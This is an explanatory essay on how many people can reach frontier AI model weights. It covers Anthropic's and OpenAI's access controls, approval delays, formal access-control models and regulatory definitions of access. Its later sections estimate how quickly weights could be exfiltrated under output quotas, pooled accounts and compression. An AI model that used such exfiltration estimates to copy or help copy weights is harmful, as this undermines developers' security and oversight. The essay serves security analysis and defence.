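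Its strongest statement about insiders dates from version 3.0. Once AI systems can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access" could not use that access to do significantly more catastrophic harm. A company would probably need controls or monitoring that bind everyone, including its chief executive and most privileged engineers. The recommendation would presumably also cover someone in Helen's position, since she could request the access and then misuse it. The standard in version 2.2 did not cover people with maximal access.

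However, this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such recommendations on its own. Its more modest plan for itself is to keep comprehensive logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behavior by insiders, whether human or AI. It also promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, and links to their May 2025 announcement. Two-party control is therefore probably still in place, though Anthropic reserves the right to change particular measures as long as the protection remains at least as strong.

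The recommendations also partly address Habryka's scenario. Anthropic says that if a credible safety regime covered the whole industry, the companies subject to it would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. This could one day apply to cloud companies that develop their own models, but only if such a regime exists, and it leaves open who counts as an insider until then.

Version 3.4 sets no maximum number of people with access to the weights. The one number it gives for access to sensitive information is a minimum. Anthropic must share the unredacted text of its Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models every three to six months, with at least 200 employees. Previously, it had to share the text with all staff who had regular clearance. Anthropic says it made the change because it needs more internal compartmentalization as it grows.

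Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first of these reports, appeared in February and includes an appendix on weight security. It lists controls against weight theft among the ASL-3 protections that covered Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model that was also widely used, had only the less extensive ASL-2 protections. The number of people with access may therefore depend on which model's weights are meant. Anthropic described two-party control as covering "model weights" in general, so the same approval process may apply to both models, but other restrictions could differ.

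Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14, 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post about the report on the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is, offline monitoring still did not cover all employees or all usage on sensitive clusters of machines. This suggests that Anthropic had not finished the comprehensive logging it planned. However, the monitoring seems to be of how staff use AI models inside the company, so the gap doesn't show that anyone could open the weights unobserved.

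The same blog notes that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models have identical weights. Anthropic released Fable 5 generally, with broader filters that block dangerous requests, and offered Mythos 5 only by invitation. An employee who copied the weights of one model would also have the other, and the copy would not include the filters.

The August report also covers unauthorized access by contractors. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. The route stayed open for several weeks, and Anthropic closed it on the day it found out from an outside tip. Nobody took any weights, but a count based on the company's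 permissions would have missed these contractors until someone noticed the breach, because they had never been granted that access.

### OpenAI's AccessManager

OpenAI's main public account of temporary access to weights, *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, is older, dating from June 2024. It describes an internal service called AccessManager, which handles employees' requests for access. Anyone who wants access to sensitive resources, such as the storage that holds model weights, needs approval from multiple parties. OpenAI sets each grant to expire after a specified period "if not renewed".

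Those three words distinguish AccessManager from Anthropic's control, as each company describes it. Anthropic requires a second person to authorize each request when it is made, and the permission then expires. OpenAI's wording allows an existing grant to continue, but OpenAI doesn't say how long each period lasts or how renewal works. If the periods are short and every renewal needs the same approval as the original request, the two systems work in much the same way. If a holder can renew with a click, or if a period lasts several months, some employees could have access all year.

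The difference also affects where each system would fall on RAND's scale. On the published descriptions, Anthropic's control is closer to the just-in-time access that RAND wants at SL4. OpenAI's may be too, but its description establishes only periodic renewal, which is enough for SL3.

"Multi-party approval" is also ambiguous. It could mean that two colleagues must approve a request, or that the requester counts as one party and a single approver as the other. The choice determines how many people an attacker has to deceive or recruit, and a company could use either arrangement without changing the number of employees who may request access.

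As of October 2026, OpenAI's description is more than two years old. It is evidence that OpenAI had ended permanent access to at least some of its most sensitive storage by mid-2024, but the system may have changed considerably since then. OpenAI does not appear to have published a later account in similar detail, or the number of employees who have access or may request it.

### What other developers have made public

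Google and Microsoft have explained temporary access at greater length than either Anthropic or OpenAI, but their accounts cover production services and customers' administrator roles. Both companies could use the same methods to protect the AI models they develop, but neither account describes who can reach the weights of Google's Gemini models or Microsoft's own.

Comparable accounts of how employees get temporary access to weights are hard to find for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. None of the four appears to have published how many people have such access or how many could get it on request.

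This silence is weak evidence about how good their security is. Companies have reasons to withhold details that would help an attacker, and Anthropic cited the need to protect sensitive information when it published only an outline of its planned controls. That is a strong reason to withhold the names of approvers or the exact steps of an emergency procedure, but a weaker reason to withhold a total, since a thief who learned that 80 people may request access would still have to identify them. The most specific public figures for any of these companies seem to be Habryka's guesses about Anthropic.

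## Whether being able to obtain access is the same as having it

Anthropic's 2025 footnote put people who could request access to weights in the same class as people who already had it, and neither Habryka nor Karnofsky objected to that part. A company that wanted to report a low number might object. If Helen is allowed to request access to the weight file but has no grant at noon, she can't open it then any more than a salesperson can. Whether a headcount should include her depends on what the number is for and how hard it would be for her to get access.

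### The case for counting eligible people

The argument for including Helen has three premises: a headcount is meant to include the people whose bad faith or stolen account could lead to theft, an eligible person can get access through an ordinary request, and approvers seldom stop a request that looks routine. If all three are true, Helen's bad faith could lead to theft much as Tomas's could, and a count that omits her understates the risk.

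The premise about purpose fits the usual reason for wanting a small number, which is that an attacker can bribe, threaten or impersonate each person with access. If an attacker recruits an engineer in March, it doesn't matter whether she had a grant that day. But taken literally, the premise covers too many people. Almost anyone at the company could contribute to a theft with enough help from others, so the count needs a limit on how much help to assume. The premise also doesn't fit every use of a headcount. A security team responding to a break-in at noon wants to know which accounts could open the file immediately, and the right answer for them is Tomas and Ruth.

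An ordinary request is enough for some eligible people but not for others. Suppose a company makes 300 engineers eligible because they share a job title, but only 40 of them ever work with the weights. The other 260 would have to invent a reason for their request. Inventing one is easy if the form accepts any text and hard if, as at Google, the most sensitive requests must refer to an ongoing emergency. If a role needs no approval, which Microsoft allows, nobody can refuse the request.

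The discussion of approval delay covers the evidence on how often approvers stop malicious requests. But counting Helen as zero would be justified only if approvers caught nearly all of them. Suppose they caught nine out of ten. If eligible people and holders of standing privileges were equally likely to attempt a theft, each eligible person would carry about a tenth of the risk of a standing holder, and 200 eligible people would matter about as much as 20 standing holders.

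Approvers may also be unable to tell from a request that the access will be misused. Helen could ask for access for an honest reason, receive it, and copy the file while doing the work she described. Even an excellent approver would have had no reason to refuse her.

### The case for leaving them out

People who would leave Helen out are right that eligibility alone does not let her reach the weights. This matters most when a theft has to be quick. An intruder who expects to lose Helen's account within the hour gets nothing unless an approver approves a request in that time, though a patient one can wait for her next grant. Helen is therefore less of a risk than Tomas on any given day, which is a reason to distinguish them but not to ignore her.

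Requesting access also exposes Helen, because she has to give a colleague her name and her reason, and the access log keeps both. An employee with a career to lose may well decide against making a malicious request. The risk deters her more if she asks only once a year, since any request stands out, than if her job requires three grants a week and a malicious request looks like the rest. An impostor has less to fear because the name in the log is Helen's. If nobody reads the log until after the copy has left the building, it may help to convict the thief but won't recover the weights.

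The remaining argument is about incentives. Suppose a company makes all 40 people with standing access request it instead. In the earlier example, this cut the hours in which a thief could use their accounts by about 98 percent, but the number of people who could get access stayed at 40. If outsiders judged the company by that number alone, it would get no credit for the change and might not bother to make it.

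Counting only active holders creates the opposite problem, since the company could make another 400 people eligible without changing the figure it reports for a quiet night. Both problems come from publishing a single number. If the company reported standing holders and eligible people separately, the reform would appear as 40 people moving from one line to the other, and the 400 additions would appear too. The argument from incentives therefore supports reporting both groups separately rather than omitting one.

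### What the present permissions could lead to

Computer scientists worked out a formal version of this dispute in the 1970s. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes a system's permissions as an access matrix, with a row for each subject, such as a person or a running program, and a column for each object that needs protection. Each cell lists the rights that subject has over that object. The matrix records only what subjects may do now, but a fixed set of commands can change it, and a command may first check that certain rights are present.

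The matrix below describes Ruth's company at noon, with two people added. Marta approves requests for the weight file but can't read it. Oskar is the policy administrator.

| | Weight file | Access rules |
|---|---|---|
| Tomas | read | |
| Ruth | read, request | |
| Helen | request | |
| Marta | approve | |
| Oskar | | edit |

Suppose only two commands can add rights. The grant command gives *read* to someone who holds *request*, as long as somebody holds *approve*. The rule-change command lets anyone with *edit* add *request* or *approve* to any row, including their own.

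Two people hold *read* at noon. Harrison and colleagues ask instead whether any sequence of commands could put a particular right into a cell that lacks it, which they call the "safety" question. For *read*, the answer is yes, since a single use of the grant command gives it to Helen. Oskar can also get it without anyone else's help, by adding *request* and then *approve* to his own row and using the grant command as both requester and approver. A ban on approving one's own requests would stop him only if he couldn't lift the ban or approve from a second account.

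In the 1976 terminology, this system "leaks" *read*. The term sounds worse than it is because, as Harrison and colleagues point out, any interesting system lets people gain some rights. For a more useful answer, they recommend deleting trusted people from the matrix before asking whether the system leaks, so that the answer covers only what the others could do.

The two sides disagree about whom to trust. If the company deletes Marta because it trusts her never to approve a bad request, Helen can no longer get *read* through her. But Oskar can still give *read* to himself, and he can appoint a new approver for Helen. The leak disappears only when the company deletes Oskar too. Anyone who leaves eligible people out of a headcount is therefore trusting both the approvers and the policy administrators, and should be able to say why.

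Harrison and colleagues count a right as leaked even if the system deletes it immediately. One of their examples is a command that adds a *read* right and removes it in the next step, leaving the matrix unchanged. They explain that in a real system, code running between those steps would pass the file's contents to another file or process. Ruth's eight-hour grant leaves far more time for this.

Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found that the safety question was ambiguous. Ruth's right to read the file expires at 18:05, and she may get it again the next morning. Under the formal definition of 1976, the new grant is a leak because her cell lacked *read* just before it. It isn't a leak if the comparison is with the starting matrix at noon, when she had *read*. Tripunitara and Li think Harrison and colleagues most likely intended the comparison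 with the starting matrix. Under that definition, a list of everyone who could gain access from noon onward omits the people who already have it at noon, so a company would have to add them to get a full count.

### Whether a company can work out the answer

The best-known result in the 1976 paper is that the safety question is undecidable in general, which means no single procedure can answer it correctly for every system. The proof uses a Turing machine, an idealized computer that moves along an endless tape, reading and writing symbols. Harrison and colleagues showed how to build an access matrix that imitates any such machine. Each square of the tape becomes a subject, and the symbol in the square becomes a right that the subject holds over itself. Each move of the machine becomes a command, and when the machine needs more tape, a command creates a new subject. They arranged the commands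 so that a chosen right leaks if and only if the machine reaches its final state. Since no procedure can tell for every machine whether it will reach that state, none can tell for every access matrix whether the right will leak.

Counting who has access means answering a narrower question, such as whether Helen could ever read this particular file. Tripunitara and Li proved that this question is undecidable too. They also found errors in two of the supporting arguments from 1976 and replaced those arguments, but the main result stands.

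None of this excuses a company from counting the people who could obtain access. The 1976 result shows that one can design rules for which the calculation is impossible. Miller and Shapiro complain in *Paradigm Regained* that people often misread it as saying that nobody can ever do the calculation, which researchers have proved possible for at least three actual protection systems. Harrison and colleagues made a similar point themselves, and gave a procedure for systems in which each command makes only one change.

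At Ruth's company, it is easy to work out who could obtain *read*. The commands can add only three rights to the weight-file column, so with 1,000 employees there are at most 3,000 entries to fill. Software can apply the commands repeatedly until they add nothing new, then list everyone who has *read*. It can ignore the expiry of grants because the commands only check that rights are present, so removing a right never makes another command possible. Real systems have many more rules, some of which depend on each other. Harrison and colleagues showed that the question can remain very hard even if nobody can create new subjects or objects. If a company's rules are too complicated for it to work out who could reach the weights, it has a reason to simplify them.

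### How many people have to take part

At Ruth's company, such software would list all 1,000 employees, because Oskar can make any of them eligible. That list would be too long to be useful. A better measure would also reflect whose help each person needs.

*Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) uses a model that researchers developed in response to the undecidability result. The model represents permissions as labelled arrows between subjects and objects. If Ruth has a *take* arrow to Helen, she can acquire any right that Helen holds. If she has a *grant* arrow to Helen, she can give Helen any right she holds herself. Subjects can also create new subjects or objects and remove rights. Because these four rules are fixed, a computer can check, in time proportional to the size of the diagram, whether someone could get a right.

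Snyder distinguishes several possible meanings of "could get". His "can share" test assumes that everyone cooperates. Bishop explains in *Applying the Take-Grant Protection Model* that two cooperating people can move a right along an arrow in either direction. Anyone in a group connected by such arrows can therefore obtain any right that another member has.

Snyder's "can steal" test is stricter, since nobody who held the right at the outset may grant it to anyone. They can still take part in other ways, because Snyder notes that a thief could dupe them. He also measures the "conspiracy", the smallest number of people who must act for someone else to obtain the right.

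Ruth's company doesn't follow the take-grant rules exactly, but we can count conspirators there in the same way. Tomas can read the file alone, and Oskar can give himself access alone, so each is a conspiracy of one. Helen needs Marta's help, so theirs is a conspiracy of two. A salesperson also needs just one accomplice, because Oskar could make him eligible, appoint himself as an approver and then approve the request.

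By this measure, Helen is no closer to the weights than the salesperson. They differ in what the other person has to do. Marta approves requests like Helen's every week and could help a thief without knowing it. Oskar would have to do something outside his normal work, and he would probably notice. A good rule for counting has to capture this difference, and neither the number of steps nor the number of participants does.

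### Permission and authority

So far, getting access has meant getting a right recorded in the system, but Miller and Shapiro point out that people can get access without one. In their example, Alice has permission to read a file and Bob doesn't, but Alice sends Bob copies of the text. Bob then has what they call authority to read the file. Permission covers what someone may do directly, and authority also includes what they can bring about through others.

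Ruth could do the same for Helen on the afternoon of her grant by copying part of the weight file to a folder that Helen can open. The weight file's entries in the access matrix would not change, and the access log would show only Ruth's session. Bishop's version of the take-grant model has separate rules for such cases, in which information moves but rights do not. Bishop's later paper, *Conspiracy and Information Flow in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (1996), calculates how many people must act for information to pass from one person to another, and uses the result to narrow down who could have taken part in a theft.

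Authority can also pass through software. On ordinary operating systems, a program can do whatever the user who starts it can do. Miller and Shapiro give the example of Solitaire, which could search the player's email for anything worth selling without breaking the system's rules. If Ruth uses a debugging tool to inspect the weights, the people who maintain the tool have some authority over the weights while it runs, even if none of them is allowed to request access.

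Miller and Shapiro argue that security depends on authority, and they are surely right about theft, since a copy of the weights is equally useful to a thief however they got it. But from a list of permissions alone, a company can conclude only that a person will never get access or that they might. To say more, it has to know how people and programs behave. For instance, if Helen could reach the weights only through a program that ran a few harmless commands, she would have much less authority than her *read* right suggested.

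A headcount based on eligibility is therefore a compromise. It counts not only people who have permission today but also those who could get it tomorrow, whom the company can find in its entitlement record. It leaves out anyone Ruth might send a file to, because no record could list them.

### What official rules treat as access

Regulators have faced the same choice with other dangerous things and have chosen differently. The United States restricts the possession of select agents, which are pathogens and toxins that could seriously threaten public health. *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, counts a person as having access if they possess an agent or have "the ability to gain possession" of one. The same wording appears in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Restricting access to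 select agents and toxins; security risk assessments* (2005).

The definition of access determines whom the government has to check. A registered laboratory may not give anyone access until federal officials have approved that person, following a security risk assessment by the Attorney General. Checking someone who can already reach the agent may be too late. The same reasoning applies to model weights if a company screens people before trusting them with access, as RAND recommends. A company that screened only people who currently hold access would have to finish screening Helen between her request and its approval, which took 25 minutes in Ruth's case.

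Helen's critics can also draw on the regulation, because it doesn't specify how many steps, or whose consent, may stand between a person and possession. Someone who carries the key to the freezer clearly has the ability to gain possession, but the case is harder for someone who has to ask a colleague for the key, which is closer to Helen's position. The regulation therefore supports counting potential access in general, but doesn't settle whether Helen's counts.

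It also distinguishes official approval from access. Approval lasts for up to three years, but an approved scientist does not have access if her laboratory gives her no way to reach the agents.

US export rules, by contrast, distinguish being able to obtain technology from receiving it. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen can count as an export even inside the United States, so companies need to know exactly when sharing occurs. In *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that a foreign person's "theoretical or potential access" is not a "release" because it does not reveal anything. Some commenters wanted the regulation itself to make this more explicit, but the Bureau thought the intent was already clear.

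The State Department, which controls exports of military technical data, confirmed the same position in September 2016. According to the law firm Steptoe, this was a notable change, since the department had long treated theoretical access by a foreign person as an export.

The export rules don't support counting Tomas and leaving out Helen, though a company might cite them as a precedent. A headcount based on those rules would include only people who had actually seen the weights, so it would leave out Tomas too if he had a permanent grant but had never opened the file. The select-agent definition plainly includes Tomas and arguably includes Helen. A count of active holders includes whoever holds a grant, a test that neither regulation uses.

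The definitions differ because regulators use them for different things. The export definition helps establish whether an event that required a license has taken place. The select-agent definition identifies people who need checking before anything happens. A headcount meant to indicate the risk of theft is much closer in purpose to the select-agent definition, because identifying people only after a theft is too late to protect the weights.

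A third option is to count both groups separately, as the US has done for security clearances. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence has reported how many people are eligible for access to classified information and how many are "in access". The comparison with weights is imperfect, because someone with a clearance who isn't in access generally needs a further decision that their job requires it, whereas Ruth's company made that decision about Helen when it put her on the list. But with separate counts, an employer gets credit for keeping down the number of people with current access, without hiding how many others have already passed the vetting.

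### Where to stop counting

A company that counts eligible people also has to decide whether to count people who might become eligible. One possible rule is to include anyone who could get access in one ordinary step, without a new decision about their role. This would include Helen, because she only has to file a request and her company has already decided that her job may involve reading weights. It would exclude the salesperson, because someone would first have to decide that his job should involve reading them. Both results seem right, but other cases are harder.

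Suppose the rules allow an engineer, Pavel, to request access, but his requests are always refused. If software refuses him automatically, he isn't eligible in any useful sense, even if he is on the list. If people refuse him, a new approver or a better excuse could change the result. Even after 30 refusals in a row, the true approval rate could be as high as about 10 percent, using the usual 95 percent confidence limit, and that assumes a thief would submit the same sort of request. The stopping rule therefore rightly includes Pavel. If his company finds this misleading, it can remove him from the list, and it loses nothing by doing so if nobody ever intends to approve him.

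Suppose that Ingrid isn't eligible for access but can become eligible by filling in a form. If her manager has to confirm that she has joined a team that works with weights, this is a new decision about her role, and the rule rightly excludes her. But if software accepts every form, nobody makes a decision. The rule still excludes her because she is two steps from access, the form and the request, even though she is hardly further away than Helen. If all 3,000 employees of her company can fill in the same form, all 3,000 could get access. The one-step limit would hide this, and a company could exploit the limit by adding a form to its process.

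Marta, the approver who can't read the weights, doesn't have access to them. She can't open the file or request it, and she can use her power to approve only when somebody else makes a request. In the take-grant model, she couldn't pass on the right to read, because people can grant only rights that they hold themselves. At Ruth's company, the access system creates the grant when Marta approves it. She does increase the risk of theft, since bribing her would remove an obstacle for any thief eligible to request access. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers knowingly giving someone a password that will lead to a release to be "tantamount" to making the release, which suggests that a corrupt approver would share the blame for a theft even though she never had access herself.

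The company should therefore list approvers on a separate line. This changes if they are also eligible, as they may well be when engineers approve each other's requests. If Marta were also eligible, she would be in the same position as Helen, and the two could approve each other's requests. The company should still count her only once in its total.

The stopping rule fails for Oskar, the policy administrator. It excludes him both because adding himself to the list is not an ordinary step for him and because doing so amounts to a new decision about his role. Yet unlike Helen, he can reach the weights without anyone's agreement. The rule treats a decision about someone's role as an obstacle, but it is not an obstacle for someone who can make that decision himself.

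Both failures have the same remedy. The company should drop the limit on steps and ask who makes the decision. It would then count anyone who could get a grant without another person first deciding that their role should include access. The two versions compare as follows:

| Person | One ordinary step, no new decision about role | No decision about role by another person |
|---|---|---|
| Helen, who may request access | Counted | Counted |
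| Pavel, whose requests approvers always refuse | Counted | Counted |
| Ingrid, if software accepts her form | Not counted | Counted |
| Ingrid, if her manager must approve it | Not counted | Not counted |
| Marta, who may approve requests but not make them | Not counted | Not counted |
| Oskar, who can change the rules alone | Not counted | Counted |
| A salesperson | Not counted | Not counted |

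Yusuf, who may use the emergency route, also fits the revised version better. An emergency procedure is hardly an ordinary step, but he can use it without anyone making a further decision about his role.

Oskar would no longer count as having access if a company required a second administrator to approve every change to the rules. His access would then depend on another person's decision, as the salesperson's does. The second administrator would have to read the changes, and the requirement would have to cover changes to itself, or Oskar could remove it first.

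The revised rule still depends on grants, so it omits people who could get at the weights without one, such as the data-center technicians Habryka and Karnofsky disagreed about. It also omits a colleague Ruth sends a copy to and the maintainers of her debugging tool. A company could identify the technicians and maintainers by looking beyond its entitlement record, and could list them separately. It could find the colleague only by watching where the data goes after Ruth opens the file.

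## Approval delay, alerts and the time a copy takes

Helen counts as having access because she can get a grant without anyone first changing her role. She still has to wait for the grant, and in most systems someone has to approve it. How much this protects the weights depends on how long she waits, what the approver knows about her, and how quickly she can copy the file out once she has opened it.

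### From seconds to days

Approval is fastest when software grants it. Badman and Kosinski describe systems that sort requests by risk, approving routine ones automatically and sending sensitive ones to a person. If a company's rules treat reading a weight file as routine, Helen is in nearly the same position as Tomas, who has permanent access. Her request leaves a record, but nobody can refuse it, and a thief using her account is delayed by only a few seconds.

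A colleague's approval takes longer, and Ruth waited 25 minutes for hers. A delay like that stops a thief who loses control of the account before the approval comes through. It also gives Helen a chance to object, if the system notifies her of every request in her name through a channel the thief can't intercept.

A security review can take days. At SL3, RAND wants security staff to review sensitive actions before they take effect, and warns that this may cause a significant delay. It counts access to the weights as sensitive, along with any edit to the software people use to work with them. If the review took three days, Helen couldn't steal the file on the day she decided to. Someone else who had taken over her account would have to keep control of it for three days without anyone noticing.

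Long waits can also undo some of the benefit of short grants. An engineer who expects to wait three days for eight hours of access has good reason to request a week of access instead, or to apply before she knows whether she will need it. The company would then have more people with active access on any given day.

Measured approval times are hard to find, and the few available don't concern model weights. Okta, which sells access-management software, reports in its customer story *Wealthsimple cuts app access wait time from 48-plus hours to one hour* (2024) that automation cut the wait for access to ordinary applications to one hour at Wealthsimple, a Canadian financial company. Employees had previously waited at least 48 hours, and sometimes up to five days.

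A long approval time is poor evidence that anyone thought hard about the request. Wealthsimple had five IT staff serving more than 1,100 users and over 200 applications, so the old delay probably reflected a queue more than careful scrutiny. The software company GitLab's *Access Requests (AR) FAQs* advises employees whose request has been open for a while to check that they filled it in completely and tagged their manager and the person who sets up the access, which suggests that some requests are delayed by missing information or tags.

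### A stolen account and a dishonest colleague

Suppose a thief takes over Helen's account and requests the weight file. Marta, the approver, works with Helen and knows she is on holiday, or that her current project has nothing to do with this model. The thief has to invent a reason that fits Helen's real work, and Marta can expose the fraud by phoning Helen rather than replying to the message, since the reply may go to the thief.

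An approver who doesn't know Helen has little except the form to base a decision on. The messaging company Discord built its own access portal partly to address this problem. According to Discord's *access a new portal for managing internal authorization*, access decisions often fall to IT or security staff who know little about the resource. Segment moved these decisions to people close to each system for a similar reason.

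None of this helps much if Helen herself is dishonest, since her reason for asking may be real. A phone call would only confirm that she made the request, and knowing Helen well could make Marta less careful.

Marta might notice a change in Helen's behavior. According to a US Department of Defense report cited by RAND, people had noticed something worrying before the arrest in almost 40 percent of cases in which employees were convicted of taking data. In the remaining cases, there was apparently no warning an approver could have acted on. Approvers wouldn't necessarily refuse 40 percent of dishonest requests, because the figure covers only people who were caught, and a colleague who finds Helen unusually bitter or secretive may not connect this with a request to debug a model.

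A second approver makes it harder for a dishonest employee to act without an accomplice. In their SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues call for two people to authorize sensitive operations on the most closely protected models. For operations on weights, at least one must have the highest of the draft's five internal clearance levels. The draft builds on a US government catalogue of security controls, which suggests rotating approvers to reduce the risk of collusion.

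Rotating approvers makes it harder for Helen to cultivate a friendly one, but the approver may then not know her well enough to notice someone impersonating her. A company could address both problems by requiring one approver from Helen's team and another from a rotating group outside it.

### When approvers are slow but never refuse

An approver can protect the weights by refusing malicious requests or by delaying them long enough for someone else to detect them. An approver who takes five days to answer but never refuses provides only the delay, so every malicious request will succeed unless someone else discovers the problem first.

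How much that time helps depends on how likely anyone is to notice the thief. Suppose the security team has a 1 percent chance each day of discovering that a thief controls Helen's account. Its chance over five days is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5 percent. Over the 25 minutes that Ruth waited, it is less than 0.02 percent. An approver who answered instantly but refused one malicious request in 20 would therefore do about as much good as the five-day wait. A company relying on delay alone would have to make everyone wait 69 days to match an approver who refused half of all malicious requests.

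The 1 percent figure is invented, but the comparison shows why a delay is a poor substitute for a careful approver. A delay helps even less against a dishonest employee, because the security team has no intruder to find. It might still stop someone from acting on impulse, for instance after learning that she is about to lose her job.

No AI developer appears to have published how often its approvers refuse requests for weights. Refusal rates from other organizations are also hard to find, as are studies of how carefully people read routine requests. Companies may have measured both privately, but without published data, the argument for counting eligible people as having access is incomplete.

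A published refusal rate wouldn't by itself show how carefully approvers check requests. If they refuse 1 percent, they may be accepting almost anything or receiving very few bad requests. A test would be more informative. RAND already wants outside testers at SL3 to receive employee credentials to look for weaknesses in the defenses against insiders. The testers could use those credentials to file requests with false reasons and count how many of the requests the approvers refuse.

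If approvers caught 27 of 30 false requests in a test, their estimated success rate would be 90 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 73 to 98 percent. At the 90 percent rate assumed in the last section, 200 eligible people were about as risky as 20 people with standing access. Across the confidence interval, the equivalent number could be from about 4 to 53. The company would also learn more about stolen accounts than about dishonest employees, who may be able to give approvers a true reason for their request.

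### How a waiting period can help

At SL4, RAND's time-buffered review requires at least 24 hours between the proposal and approval of a change to the software that controls access to the weights. The wait gives several people time to see the proposal and block it if it looks malicious. RAND is concerned that an attacker who controls several employees' devices could use them to propose and approve a change overnight, before anyone else has a chance to read it.

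An approval delay helps only if the team reads the proposed change during that time. A change proposed on Saturday morning could satisfy a 24-hour rule on Sunday, before most of the team returned to work. A company could avoid this by counting only working hours, or by requiring a set number of people to confirm that they have read the proposal.

The review covers changes to code, so it wouldn't delay Helen's request for a grant. A company could extend it to the rules that decide who may request access. Oskar, who can now change those rules alone, would then have to leave his change visible to his colleagues for a day. If they could block it, he could no longer give himself access without anyone's agreement, provided he couldn't also switch off the waiting period.

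It isn't clear whether any AI developer enforces such a wait. In May 2025, Anthropic listed several controls on changes to its code, including additional reviews for some changes, cryptographic signatures and designated teams responsible for critical parts. It also used its AI model Claude to help review routine changes. The list did not include a minimum waiting period. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues goes further in one respect, banning interactive coding wherever software has direct access to the most closely protected weights. All code would have to be tested and signed before it could run there, so Ruth couldn't type a new command while debugging.

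### How long copying takes

Once a person has unrestricted access to the file, the time it takes to copy depends on its size and the connection speed. A file of 1 terabyte (TB) contains 8 trillion bits, so copying it at 10 gigabits a second takes 800 seconds, or a little over 13 minutes.

Ruth's eight-hour grant would leave time for 36 copies, and a one-hour grant would leave time for four. A 15-minute grant would be too short for much useful debugging but still long enough for one copy. An eight-hour grant would end before a copy was complete only if the data left at less than about 280 megabits a second. Even then, the thief could keep the partial copy and continue during the next grant.

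A short grant helps mainly because it leaves Ruth's account without access on most days. Once a grant is in force, its length makes little difference to anyone with a fast connection, whether that is Ruth or an intruder who controls her laptop.

### Limiting how much data can leave

Frontier models are so large that a company can make copying much slower and still allow some useful work. RAND recommends an output-restricted machine at SL3, and in one of its examples the machine releases no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. That is roughly nine times what one person could read, since RAND estimates that people can't read more than about 100 bits a second. During an eight-hour grant, at most 3.2 megabytes could leave the machine, or about three millionths of a 1 TB file.

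RAND also suggests a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte (GB) for each approved researcher. One person using the whole quota would need 1,000 months, or 83 years, to copy a 1 TB file. With the quotas of 50 accounts, it would take 20 months. Fifty employees are unlikely to conspire for that long, but an attacker who broke into the company's identity system might control many accounts at once. Some account owners would probably notice that their quotas had been used up.

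These times are too optimistic because a thief may not need the whole file. RAND notes that models can still perform well when each weight is stored in 4 bits. If the original uses 16 bits, this cuts the size by three-quarters. Many models also consist of parts that specialize in different inputs, and perhaps 25 percent of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. Together, the two reductions would leave one-sixteenth of the file. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that a thief needs to copy no more than a tenth of the file, and preferably even less.

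That discount may not be large enough. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate that a thief could shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of performance, although they tested this on models far smaller than frontier ones. They also treat detection as having a fixed chance of happening each day. The table does the same, using the invented 1 percent from before and 30-day months:

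| Effective size of a 1 TB file | One researcher's quota | 50 pooled quotas | Chance of detecting the pooled theft in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB, with no discount | 1,000 months | 20 months | 99.8 percent |
| 100 GB, ten times smaller | 100 months | 2 months | 45 percent |
| 10 GB, a hundred times smaller | 10 months | 6 days | 6 percent |

The minimum discount raises the pooled theft's chance of success from almost zero to slightly more than half. With the largest estimate from Brown and colleagues, the theft would take less than a week. A single researcher would still need 10 months, so the quota remains a strong protection against one dishonest person.

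RAND's example limits are inconsistent for a model with 1 TB of weights. RAND suggests keeping the machine's total output below 1 percent of the weights per year, which is 10 GB. One researcher using the full monthly quota would take out 12 GB a year, and 50 would take out 600 GB. The hourly limit is stricter, allowing about 3.5 GB a year. RAND presents these figures as examples, so a company should work out its own limit from the effective size of its model instead of copying them.

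Individual quotas make the number of eligible people matter again. Suppose 200 engineers may request access and each gets a quota of 1 GB a month after activating it. An attacker who could use all their accounts would need only half a month to take 100 GB, even if few engineers had a grant at any one time. A company could prevent this by limiting the number of accounts that receive a quota, as RAND suggests, or by setting one limit for the whole machine, so that adding engineers would not let data leave any faster.

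### Where output limits don't reach

Some work needs more data than an output limit allows. RAND's SL3 benchmark lets up to 50 people use the weights freely on an isolated network, with unlimited output inside the room. Security there depends on blocking every external connection and stopping people from carrying in phones or storage devices. A short access grant limits how long someone can be in the room, but a person who smuggled in a disk might need only minutes to copy the weights.

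Other staff have to make complete copies of the weights, for example when the company opens a new data center. RAND wants several people, including a senior executive, to approve each operation and the number of copies in advance. For the 20 people allowed to do this, the approvers' judgment matters more than how long the access lasts, because the task is to copy the weights.

The limits are harder to work within when they cover a model that serves the public. At SL4, RAND extends them to every connection between the protected machines and the outside world, and wants hardware, such as cables with limited capacity, to enforce them. Its example limit is 5 percent of the size of the weights per year. For a 1 TB model, that is 50 GB a year, or about 1,600 characters of plain text a second for all users of those machines combined, which is far less than a popular chatbot would need.

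This helps to explain why the experts RAND consulted disagreed so strongly about rate limits. Some thought the limits were an extremely useful protection and need not interfere much with legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it. Both could be right about different systems. A research machine that only has to show a few numbers on a screen can work under a tight limit, but a machine that answers millions of users cannot, unless the company finds ways to send out less data.

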